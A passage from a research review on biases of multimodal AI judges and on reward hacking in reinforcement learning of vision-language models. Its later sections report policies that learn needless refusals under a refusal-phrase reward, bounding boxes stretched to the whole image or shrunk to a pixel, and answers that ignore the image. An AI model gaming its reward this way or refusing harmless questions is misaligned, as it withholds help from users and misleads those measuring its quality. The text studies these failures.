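If judges favour different models, combining their scores should cancel some of the bias. Koyama and colleagues built an ensemble called Pomms by adding judges one at a time, choosing those that improved agreement with human ratings. They weighted the judges using a form of linear regression on 26,382 human-rated captions.

An ensemble of five judges (GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2) had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The researchers measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which shows how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of captions. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with people, the ensemble scored 56.4 and GPT-4o 56.1 on new captions from the collection used to set the weights. On a second collection, the ensemble scored 59.0, below GPT-4o's 61.5.

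A smaller ensemble of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2 may be the better choice. It had a self-preference score of 0.45 and agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on both collections (56.6 and 62.7), even though InternVL2.5 had the highest self-preference score of any judge.

An ensemble can have an overall self-preference score near zero and still favour some models over others. The five-judge version favoured DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL (0.67 each) and marked down LLaVA-OneVision (−0.90), although LLaVA-OneVision was one of its judges. Learned weights may not matter much. In the Semantic Machine Intelligence Lab's comparison, taking the median of the judges' scores gave a self-preference score of −0.40, further from zero than the 0.15 with learned weights, but agreed with people slightly more on the first collection and clearly more on the second. The main drawback of any such ensemble is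 that several models must read every caption.

Voting also helped on questions about images. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models grade one another's answers against a reference answer. On 400 conversations that people had also graded, the majority verdict was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

### Self-preference and the size of multimodal judges

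Koyama and colleagues' self-preference scores show no clear trend with model size. Without references, the rank correlation between size and self-preference is about 0.2 across the ten models with known parameter counts, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that every larger model scores higher. With only ten models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. With references, the correlation is about zero across the nine models with a published score. Six of the models have between 7B and 9B parameters, yet their scores with references run from 0.49 to 3.02, almost the full range in the study, so training and design have a large effect even when size is nearly constant.

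These results neither confirm nor refute the text-only result of Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5 judges showed much less self-preference above 7B. Only two of the ten open multimodal models are larger than 9B. One of them, DeepSeek-VL2, is a mixture of experts, so its 27.5B parameter count is hard to compare with the others. GPT-4o and Gemini could be far larger, but their sizes are unknown and their scores with references are near opposite ends of the range. One-sentence captions also leave little room for differences in style or reasoning that might appear in longer answers.

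No two of the 12 models are different sizes of the same model. The closest pair is LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which share an image encoder and use Vicuna language models. The larger model had slightly higher self-preference both with references (2.36 against 2.16) and without them (1.26 against 1.09). But the smaller model is also newer and was trained on different data, and gaps this small could easily come from changes in the other judges' verdicts.

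Teja and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a size series. Their 11 models range from 3B to 32B and include three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and three of Qwen3-VL. The models answered 300 questions about 93 scenes, with the questions and images presented in 16 different ways, and all 11 graded each of the resulting 158,400 conversations. Teja and colleagues calculated self-preference as

share of own answers accepted − average for that model's answers − average for that judge + overall average.

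Unlike Koyama and colleagues' score, this one keeps the original units. All eleven models favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did so by 12.9 points. Based on the published average, the other ten averaged about 1.6 points. Ministral-3-8B had the lowest value, at 0.5 points.

The 3B model's result agrees with the text-only finding, but poor judgment could produce the same result without favouritism. Suppose the judges accept 60% of all answers on average but only 30% of the weakest model's. If the weakest model guesses when judging, it accepts 50% of all answers, including its own. The formula then gives 50 − 30 − 50 + 60 = 30 points of apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the weakest model at answering the questions, so its 12.9 points may be partly due to this effect. Koyama and colleagues' first pass reduces this problem because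 it rescales the scores of a judge that barely distinguishes between models.

Teja and colleagues' result may also be weak evidence about how models judge images. Their published grading prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the conversation, but has no place for the image. The judges could do the task by comparing two short texts.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study of how self-preference changes with model size in judges that see images. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that multimodal judges tend to score their own outputs higher, but it compares only three models. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests position and length bias in three model families that would suit such a study: Qwen3-VL from 2B to 32B, InternVL3.5 from 1B to 14B and Gemma 3 from 4B to 27B. Researchers could have these models describe images and judge one another's descriptions, with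 human ratings as the gold standard. They would also need to check whether each judge bases its verdict on the image at all.

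## Whether multimodal judges use the image, and whether size helps

Unlike a text-only judge, a multimodal judge has to compare the text with an image, and it can fail in two ways. It may misread the image, as Gemini did when it gave full marks to its own caption about beehives. It may also decide from the question and the answer alone, so that a fluent, detailed answer wins whatever the image shows. The second failure is easy to miss on an ordinary test because answers that sound right are often correct.

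### Taking the evidence away

*MM-JudgeBias* tests for this by changing one part of the judge's input. The judge scores an answer to a question about an image from 1 to 10, then scores the same answer again after the change. Five of the nine changes remove or replace evidence: a black image, an empty question, both at once, an unrelated question, or an unrelated image. The score should then fall. The other four shouldn't matter. They add a description of the image to the question, attach an irrelevant image to a text-only question, alter the image's colours or orientation, or print words from the question on the image. (Some of these are less harmless than intended, since a mirrored page of text is harder to read.)

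If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the two measures are

Bias-Deviation (BD) = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity (BC) = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

BD applies to the first five changes and leaves out answers that started at 1, which can't fall. An answer that drops from 9 to 3 when the image goes black loses six of the eight points it could lose, so its BD is 0.75. BC applies to the four harmless changes. An answer that moves from 9 to 8 has a BC of 0.875. The best value of both is 1.

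The test has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each change, and the researchers ran it on 26 models. The average BD was 0.976 when the question was unrelated to the answer, but only 0.516 when the image was unrelated and 0.287 when the image was black. Judges almost always react to a mismatch they can find in the text, but react much less when they have to check the image.

In one case, the task was to add up figures in a 1970s financial report and compare them with the stated budget. When the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants, the judge remarked that the image was unrelated, said this did not affect the task, and graded the answer on whether its reasoning was consistent.

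BD counts falls in the score but not rises, so a judge that gave random scores would have a BD of about 0.30, slightly above the average for black images, and a BC of about 0.53. A high BD therefore means little unless BC is high too.

### Comparing sizes within a family

The table compares the open judges that come in more than one size. The two middle columns average the published results for the five changes to the evidence and the four harmless changes, respectively. The last column averages all nine.

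| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Evidence changed (BD) | Harmless changes (BC) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 0.177 | 0.529 | 0.464 | 0.893 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, reasoning | 0.293 | 0.476 | 0.580 | 0.879 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.876 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.237 | 0.648 | 0.538 | 0.854 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.358 | 0.764 | 0.539 |
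| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.332 | 0.858 | 0.566 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.099 | 0.289 | 0.341 | 0.822 | 0.555 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 0.137 | 0.464 | 0.420 | 0.816 | 0.596 |
| InternVL3.5 30B | 0.073 | 0.377 | 0.364 | 0.811 | 0.562 |
| Prometheus-Vision 7B | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.338 | 0.793 | 0.540 |
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.384 | 0.785 | 0.563 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.872 | 0.647 |
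| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.376 | 0.943 | 0.628 |

The researchers conclude that more parameters do not consistently help. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Prometheus-Vision, the larger judges were slightly less steady under harmless changes. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Critic, the two comparisons with a tenfold size gap, the 72B judge was steadier than the 7B judge under such changes but reacted less to a black or unrelated image.

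One reason may be that the 72B judges gave more uniform scores, with at most about half the variance across samples of the 7B judges' scores. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will be steady whether or not it uses the image. The small judges' reaction to missing evidence may also come partly from the same instability that lowers their BC. So these results do not clearly show that the 72B judges used the image less, but they do not suggest that they used it more either.

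The 30B models are hard to compare with the 8B models by size, because both 30B models are mixtures of experts that use only about 3B parameters for each token, fewer than the 8B models use. Reasoning also changes which Qwen3-VL model does better. The reasoning version of the 8B model did worse than the ordinary one, although reasoning raised the overall score of every other judge tested in both modes.

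Size looks more helpful among commercial models, whose parameter counts are unpublished. With reasoning, the overall score rose from 0.757 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.816 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.858 for Opus 4.5, and the order was the same without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 scores rose from 0.747 for Flash-Lite to 0.761 for Flash and 0.869 for Pro. OpenAI's models were an exception, with 0.613 for GPT-5 mini and 0.616 for GPT-5.1. When both the image and the question were missing, GPT-5.1 deducted only 20% of the points it could have, while Gemini 3 Pro deducted 99%. Size alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two flagship models, and the researchers suspect training.

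The test forces the judge to give a score even when it lacks the evidence to do so. To see whether this distorted the results, the researchers let three judges abstain. The judges abstained on 6.5% to 26% of samples, and they reacted even less to missing evidence on the samples they did score.

A better prompt helped somewhat. It told the judge to break the task into criteria, inspect the question, image and answer in turn, and only then decide. In a separate run, this prompt raised the score of the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B from 0.660 to 0.726, a gain slightly larger than the gap between the 8B and 30B reasoning models in the table. It raised LLaVA-Critic 7B's score by only 0.006.

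### When the more informative answer is wrong

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) argues that if judges pay little attention to the image, they base their verdicts on how informative an answer is, meaning how far it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples.

In a test of six judges on two existing benchmarks, removing the image from pairwise comparisons lowered agreement with people by at most about four percentage points. On the larger benchmark, which has 7,756 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, and two judges did slightly better without it. Larger models didn't consistently benefit more from the image. On the same benchmark, it added 2.8 points for a 90B Llama model and 2.9 for a 13B LLaVA model, but a 34B LLaVA model did 1.0 point worse with it.

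Next, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. People agreed with its choice on more than 90% of a sample of pairs. In about 68% of pairs on the larger benchmark, the answer humans preferred was also the more informative one. In the rest it was less informative, and the researchers treat these as cases where correctness should decide. They define informativeness bias as a judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

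They also tested a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, removing claims the image doesn't support, and merges them into one reference text. It then compares the original answers with that text. The table shows results on the larger benchmark.

| Judge | Size | Accuracy | Informative answer is better | Informative answer is worse | Bias | Accuracy with BIRCH | Bias with BIRCH |
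|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 5.6B | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 63.1% | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 71.2% | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 75.1% | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not published | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 73.4% | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 75.8% | 44.8 |

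When the more informative answer was worse, every judge was right less than half the time. The benchmark hid this problem because the more informative answer was better in about 68% of its pairs. A program that always picked that answer would beat every judge in the table before BIRCH. When the more informative answer was better in only half of the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

The judges could often detect the error. When the question was the name of a park, the first answer correctly said that the image didn't show it, while the second gave a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model replied that the name couldn't be determined when it was asked the question directly.

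This bias is related to length bias, because informative answers tend to be longer, but length explains only part of it. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the two differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and the 34B LLaVA model's fell from 60.2 to 36.7.

Larger judges were not less biased, though these five models come from different families and can't establish a trend. Phi, the smallest, had the lowest bias. It was about as accurate as Gemini Flash when the informative answer was worse, so it was no better at rejecting false detail. Its bias was lower because it was less accurate when the informative answer was better, and by this measure a judge that guessed every time would have no bias.

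BIRCH raised the accuracy of all eight judges on both benchmarks, by about 2.6 to 9.8 points. The 90B Llama model gained the most, but size doesn't predict the gain well, since the 8B LLaVA-OneVision gained 5.8 points on the larger benchmark and the older 34B LLaVA model only 2.6. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' visual ability, because a judge has to find the errors in an answer before it can correct them. A simpler method, having the judge write its own answer and use it as the reference, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1% because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out. BIRCH avoids this by building the reference from the candidate answers, but takes about twice as long to run.

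The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers corrected human labels they considered wrong before running the tests, and people may sometimes prefer the less informative answer because it is concise rather than because the other is false. The researchers also didn't train a policy against any of these judges. If the bias carried over to training, a policy could earn reward by adding confident details that the image doesn't support.

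### Choosing between images

A judge choosing between images generated for the same request can't decide from the text, but it can still decide by position. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) gave judges 300 requests for culturally specific scenes, each with three or four generated images, and asked them to pick the best image. People had already rated how well each image matched its request, from 0 to 1. Each judge saw every set in three orders, so it made 900 choices.

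This experiment is the clearest size comparison among multimodal judges, with Qwen3-VL at 4B and 8B. Seo compressed the 8B model's weights to 8 bits to fit it into memory, so the table includes a 4B run with the same compression. A judge with no position preference would choose the first image in 27.8% of calls. "Gain" is the average human rating of the chosen image minus the average rating of all images in the set. A judge that always chose the highest-rated image would have a gain of 0.199.

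| | 4B | 4B, 8-bit | 8B, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the first image | 48.8% | 48.2% | 27.3% |
| Choice changed with the order | 59.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% |
| Gain, all requests | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.097 |
| Requests with the same choice in all three orders | 40.3% | 42.7% | 57.0% |
| Gain on those requests | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| Gain on the other requests | −0.030 | −0.023 | 0.068 |

For one request, a Chilean family lunch, the 4B judge picked the first image in all three orders, so the human rating of its pick was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order. The judge still preferred the first image when Seo replaced the letters A to D with arbitrary codes, and when it no longer had to rank all the images.

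The 8B judge had almost no overall preference for the first image, but its choice depended on the order of the images in 43% of requests. Preferences for different positions can cancel out in the average, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini on text.

When the judge picks the same image every time, that image moves from slot to slot as the order rotates, so stable choices do little to favour any one slot. An overall preference for a slot must come mostly from the unstable requests. Assuming the stable choices were spread evenly across slots, the 4B judge picked the first image in about 63% of calls on its unstable requests, and the 8B judge in about 27%. The 8B judge's unstable choices therefore don't lean towards the first slot. They may reflect close decisions between good images, or preferences for different slots in different sets, but Seo's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

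This also explains why a filter that helped the small judge hurt the large one. The filter keeps a choice only when the judge picks the same image in all three orders. For the 4B judge, it removed choices that were worse than random, because most of them followed the image's position. The 8B judge's unstable choices were still better than random on average, so the filter mostly removed useful choices.

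If a developer returned a random image whenever the filter rejected a choice, the 4B judge's average gain would rise from 0.039 to about 0.057 (40.3% of 0.141), while the 8B judge's would fall from 0.097 to about 0.067. Taking a majority vote over the three orders raised the 4B judge's gain to 0.065 without discarding any requests. CLIP, a much simpler model that scores how well each image matches the text and can't be influenced by order, gained 0.069.

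Keeping only the choices on which two judges agree can be worse than not filtering. Seo paired the 4B judge with SmolVLM2, a 2.2B model that chose an image from the first two slots 93% of the time. On the 59 requests where both chose the same image, the 4B judge's gain was −0.060. Two judges that both favour early positions will often agree for that reason alone.

The comparison covers one family and one doubling of size, and Seo added the 8B run after seeing the main results. The 27.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks that the 8B judge treats all positions equally. Seo's statistical test gave p = 0.06, which a half-point difference in the first slot couldn't produce by itself, so the judge may slightly favour a later slot. Still, the fall from 48% to 27% is far too large to be chance, and the compressed 4B run rules out compression as the cause.

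### Judging answers about charts

Judging answers about charts depends more on reading exact values from the image. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges* (not Soumik's paper of the same title), tested 13 open judges of 2B to 9B on chart captions and answers to questions about charts. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of GPT-4o and a LLaVA-Critic model of about 70B. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o in pairwise comparisons, averaged over the three sets of tasks. Valid format is the share of replies in the required format. Position bias is the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, and length bias is how closely the judge's wrong choices tracked the length of the answers. The researchers did not measure bias for judges that mostly failed the format.

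| Judge | Size | Agreement with GPT-4o | Valid format | Position bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2B | 27.5% | 78.9% | 71.9% | 55.1% |
| PaliGemma | 3B | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| ChartGemma | 3B | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 3.8B | 55.2% | 83.3% | 59.6% | 69.8% |
| XGen-MM | 3.8B | 70.0% | 97.6% | 79.2% | 64.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 7B | 49.3% | 96.7% | 50.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 67.0% | 98.6% | 35.8% | 21.5% |
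| InternLM-XComposer | 7B | 70.4% | 95.9% | 35.9% | 24.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7B | 72.4% | 98.9% | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 7B | 75.6% | 99.7% | 39.6% | 76.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 7B | 59.7% | 98.9% | 42.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 8B | 52.8% | 90.3% | 45.5% | 37.4% |
| Idefics | 9B | 22.2% | 35.0% | – | – |

The best single result was LLaVA-Critic's 82.8% on captions that describe how a chart is built. The lowest scores are weak evidence of poor judgment, because a reply that the researchers' program couldn't read counted as wrong. The two 3B models therefore scored zero without necessarily preferring the worse answer. Unreadable replies also lowered the score of the largest judge, Idefics.

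Qwen2-VL is the only family here with two sizes of the same model. The 7B version agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the 2B version, and had half the position bias and less than half the length bias. This fits Seo's result for a later generation of the same family. However, part of the gain in agreement probably doesn't reflect better judging. On captions about trends, the 2B model agreed with GPT-4o only 2.5% of the time, well below chance, so unusable replies or unnecessary ties probably account for much of its low score.

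A judge can also have high agreement even when its verdicts are unstable. The 3.8B XGen-MM reached 70% agreement, and Laskar and colleagues recommend it where computing power is scarce. But if it really changed 79% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, its agreement with a fixed standard could average at most about 60% across both orders. Its 70% score probably depends on which answer the researchers showed first.

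LLaVA-Critic 7B, a model trained for grading, agreed with GPT-4o most and had the highest length bias. On a separate test of 400 charts, it had to pick the response that followed detailed instructions about format and length over one with similar content that ignored them. It was right 45.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2-VL 7B and 93.5% for mPLUG-Owl3. Laskar and colleagues did not repeat their tests without the charts, so even the high agreement scores may partly reflect answers that a judge could rank without looking at the chart.

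## Reward hacking by vision-language models from 2B to 32B parameters

The multimodal judges tested so far only graded finished answers, so no policy could learn their weaknesses. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, and measured how far they exploited flawed rewards. They varied the size of the policy. Most of the rewards came from fixed rules, and the only judge that supplied a reward was the same model throughout.

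### Deciding whether to answer

Each question came with an image, and the policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues took the questions from four published safety benchmarks and had a 397B Qwen3.5 model label each one as harmless, risky or borderline. The same model wrote a reference answer for every question, and for risky questions this was a short refusal. The main experiments left out the borderline questions.

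The policies were the 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. Each first learned to imitate 2,439 reference answers, and the resulting model served as the baseline. Reinforcement learning then used 649 further questions, 234 of them risky. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers, and the GRPO algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely. The test set had 320 questions, 81 of them risky.

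### Three rewards

The first reward only checks the answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the question's risk label. Yao and colleagues call it "outcome-only", but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct. The second reward gives fewer points for the decision to answer or refuse, and adds points for matching the reference answer. The table shows the points each reward gives for the decision alone.

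| Question | Form-only: refuse | Form-only: answer | Answer matching: refuse | Answer matching: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Borderline | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

The matching bonus is 3√c, where c is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. An answer with a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points and one with all of them earns 3, regardless of word order.

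The third reward adds visual evidence to the second. A Qwen model listed about 19 objects, people and actions for each training image. The policy gains points for mentioning listed items and loses points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. The reward doesn't check what the answer claims about an item, so a policy can earn points by naming a knife in the picture and describing it falsely.

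All three rewards also subtract 0.01 points per word. Under the form-only reward, the policy therefore earns about 1.5 points for an empty six-word reply to a harmless question, but only 0.6 for a helpful 100-word answer.

The form-only reward also favours refusing when the policy is unsure. Refusing gains 6 points over answering if the question is risky and loses 3 if it is harmless. If p is the probability that the question is risky, refusing pays when

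6p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3.

In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky. A policy that couldn't tell risky questions from the rest would therefore earn slightly more reward by refusing everything.

### Four measures of the damage

The gold judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. It marked an answer as reward hacking if, for example, the policy refused unnecessarily or ignored the question. The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the judge marked this way.

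This rate alone can't show whether training caused the failures, because the baseline may already have refused too often. Yao and colleagues therefore calculated a second rate, the newly rewarded failure rate, using only the questions on which the trained policy earned more reward than the baseline. Suppose the judge marks 30 of 100 answers as hacking, and the reward rose on 50 questions, 20 of which have hacking answers. The second rate is 40%, higher than the overall 30%, so the increases in reward went disproportionately to hacking answers. A failure that training left unchanged would earn the same reward as before, so it would not count toward the second rate.

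Yao and colleagues found this pattern for the 2B and 32B policies under both the form-only and answer-matching rewards, and they concluded that training created new failures. However, the second rate doesn't exclude every inherited failure. If the baseline already refused a harmless question and the trained policy refuses it in fewer words, the reward rises slightly and the old failure counts as newly rewarded. The judge could identify these inherited failures if it also labeled the baseline's answers.

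The other two measures compare the policy's answers before and after training. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 10. The mean quality change is the average of the new score minus the old one, and the worse rate is the share of questions on which the score fell.

### Hacking falls with size, mostly by 8B

The table gives the results without borderline questions. The last two columns are for the answer-matching reward.

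| Policy | Hacking, form-only | Hacking, answer matching | Hacking, visual keywords added | Mean quality change | Worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger policies hacked less under all three rewards. With the form-only reward, nearly all of the improvement had occurred by 8B parameters. Going from 8B to 32B changed the verdict on only about three of the 320 answers.

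Even at 32B, training on the form-only reward made 54.9% of the answers worse. Mean quality fell by 0.64, compared with 0.98 at 2B, so the average loss shrank by about a third while the hacking rate more than halved. Part of the fall in hacking may therefore come from larger policies having hacked less before training. The figures also imply that at least 36% of the 32B policy's answers got worse without counting as hacking. The length penalty may be one reason, since it rewards the policy for leaving out useful detail.

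With answer matching, average quality rose at every size, but the gains showed no steady trend across sizes. The 8B policy barely improved, and 41.7% of its answers got worse. The differences in average quality could easily be due to chance. If the changes on single questions had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over 320 questions would have a standard error of about 0.17. Each policy is also compared with its own baseline, and a larger policy that starts out better has less room to improve.

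Two answers sampled from the same policy would often get different scores, so a worse rate of 26.4% doesn't mean that training damaged a quarter of the answers. But noise that favours neither version can't make more than half of the answers worse, so the 54.9% under the form-only reward, together with the fall in average quality, is better evidence of real harm.

Adding borderline questions to the training and test sets raised the hacking rate. With the form-only reward, it rose to 48.1% at 2B and 39.3% at 4B. With answer matching, it was 30.6% at 2B and 15.8% at 32B. The increase with the form-only reward follows almost directly from the points in the first table, which favour refusing a borderline question even though the reference response answers it and adds a safety note.

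### Why larger policies may have hacked less

In text-only experiments, larger policies usually exploited a reward about as much as smaller ones, and sometimes sooner. The task may explain why the result differs here. A policy that can recognise a harmless question earns more from the form-only reward by answering it, while one that can't has a reason to refuse. If larger policies are better at recognising harmless questions, they have less reason to use refusal as a shortcut. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their broader view that larger models make better use of a good reward and can't substitute for one.

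The four policies also differed in image encoder and training precision. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the 2B and 4B models use an image encoder with 300M parameters, while the 8B and 32B models use one with 400M. The largest drop under the form-only reward, from 33.2% to 19.1%, was between 4B and 8B, where the encoder changes. The encoder can't explain the whole trend, because with answer matching the largest drop was between 2B and 4B, which have encoders of the same size. That comparison is also confounded, because Yao and colleagues compressed the 2B model to 4 bits while it learned from the reference answers and trained the others at full precision.

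### An extreme reward and three algorithms

To test whether the training algorithm changes the effect of model size, Yao and colleagues designed a reward that was almost impossible not to exploit. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for long replies. The reward did not depend on the image or the risk label. They trained 2B, 4B and 8B policies on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

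GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53%. RLOO, a similar algorithm, had a rate of 67% to 68% at every size. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had about the same rate as RLOO at 2B (67.2%), but its rate fell to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B, the lowest of the three algorithms at that size.

How the algorithms use rewards may explain some of the gap between GRPO and RLOO. Suppose one of eight answers contains the exact sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others, so that answer gets a training signal of 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives 2.65. It would give the same 2.65 if the sentence earned 50 points. GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so it may only have delayed the hacking.

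RLOO's constant rate may hide an effect of size. A policy that always refuses fails only on harmless questions, so its hacking rate can't exceed the share of harmless questions in the test. If that share was about two-thirds, RLOO's rate had already reached this maximum at 2B. Other measures got worse as the policy grew. On harmless questions, the worse rate under RLOO rose from 79.5% at 2B to 86.1% at 8B, perhaps because the larger policy's answers were better before training.

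Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement to its separate limits on how far one update can raise or lower a word's probability. They suggest that these separate limits let larger policies keep their answers varied. However, the settings they list include a single limit of 0.2, and they did not test this explanation.

DAPO also does not always gain on GRPO as policies get larger. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-VL policies for correct answers to visual reasoning questions. DAPO had the higher average accuracy at 3B (54.7% to GRPO's 51.9%), but GRPO had the higher at 7B (62.0% to DAPO's 55.8%). These are accuracies under a much better reward, not hacking rates, but they suggest that the way algorithms rank at each size may hold only for the task and reward tested.

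### Checking the image with keywords or a judge

In the size series, adding the keyword check to the reward increased hacking at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points over answer matching alone, even though a reward that includes visual evidence might be expected to reduce it. Each increase is only about seven to eleven answers and could be chance on its own. Chance is less likely given that hacking rose at every size, but the four policies answered the same test questions, so their results are not fully independent.

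Yao and colleagues think the increase occurs because keyword points are easy to earn. A policy can mention objects from the picture without using them to answer the question. The check may also discourage accurate detail, because a true description loses points if its words are in neither the list nor the reference.

They then replaced the keyword check with a model judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, on questions about charts, where a reward for format alone had risen 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The judge rated whether the image supported the answer's claims. Full support added 1 point to the reward, and no support subtracted 1. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with answer matching alone to 8.5% with the judge.

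Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but their comparison changed the task as well as the verifier. Safety questions require the model to decide whether to refuse, which chart questions rarely do, and the hacking rate on charts was already much lower. A drop of 1.5 points could also be due to chance, even with 1,000 test questions. A clean comparison would use both verifiers on the same questions.

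Another weakness of the chart result is that the same 235B model was both the verifier and the gold judge. A policy that learned to exploit that model's mistakes would earn more reward and also get higher scores from the gold judge, as in the text-only experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

### A gold judge from the same family

Qwen models also wrote the reference answers, assigned the risk labels and served as policies, so the whole safety experiment depends on one model family. Multimodal judges sometimes favour models from their own family. A constant preference would mostly cancel out when the judge compares a policy with that policy's baseline, but it would still affect the hacking rate. Favouritism could contribute to the size trend if larger policies write more like the 235B judge.

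The reference answers also link the reward to the gold standard, because answer matching rewards a policy for using the reference's words and the gold judge is given the same reference. Some of the advantage of answer matching over the form-only reward may therefore come from closer imitation of the reference.

The judge's published prompt also labels one answer as the baseline's and the other as the trained model's, and lists the baseline's first. Labels and position can both shift a judge's scores, and the average quality changes under answer matching were small, at most 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. The prompt's five criteria for hacking cover needless refusals and generic or irrelevant answers, but not helpful answers to dangerous requests, so a policy that answered every request could have a low hacking rate.

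Some evidence suggests that the judge's family matters less in other settings. *DRT* (2026) trained multimodal policies with a Qwen judge that compared their reasoning with reference solutions. Judges from two other families gave closely correlated rewards throughout training (0.937 to 0.948). Once the judge could reason well enough, its size and family also had little effect on the policies' final accuracy. But *DRT*'s judges had a detailed reference to follow, and their rewards could correlate highly even if they all made the same mistakes.

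Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of policies and used a model instead of people as the gold standard.

### Shortcuts around the image

Some forms of reward hacking depend on images, unlike needless refusal, which can occur in any language model. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes policies that are supposed to draw a box around an object but learn to game the scoring by drawing it around the whole image or shrinking it to a single pixel. If the reward counts any box that contains the object as a hit, a box around the whole image always succeeds. In object detection, where a policy lists every object it finds, it may list far too many. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how VLM-R1, a training method, reduced this behaviour with a reward that discourages long lists.

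A policy can also learn to answer from the text and ignore the image. In *Thinking with Deltas*, removing the images barely lowered the accuracy of policies trained with GRPO, and a policy trained with DAPO did 3.5% better on MathVista, a visual maths test, without the images. This is partly because many test questions can be answered from their text alone.

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tracked, during training, how often an 8B Qwen3-VL policy's answers to questions about videos stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The share was between 75% and 78% for the first 16 training steps, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. A second run gave almost the same curve.

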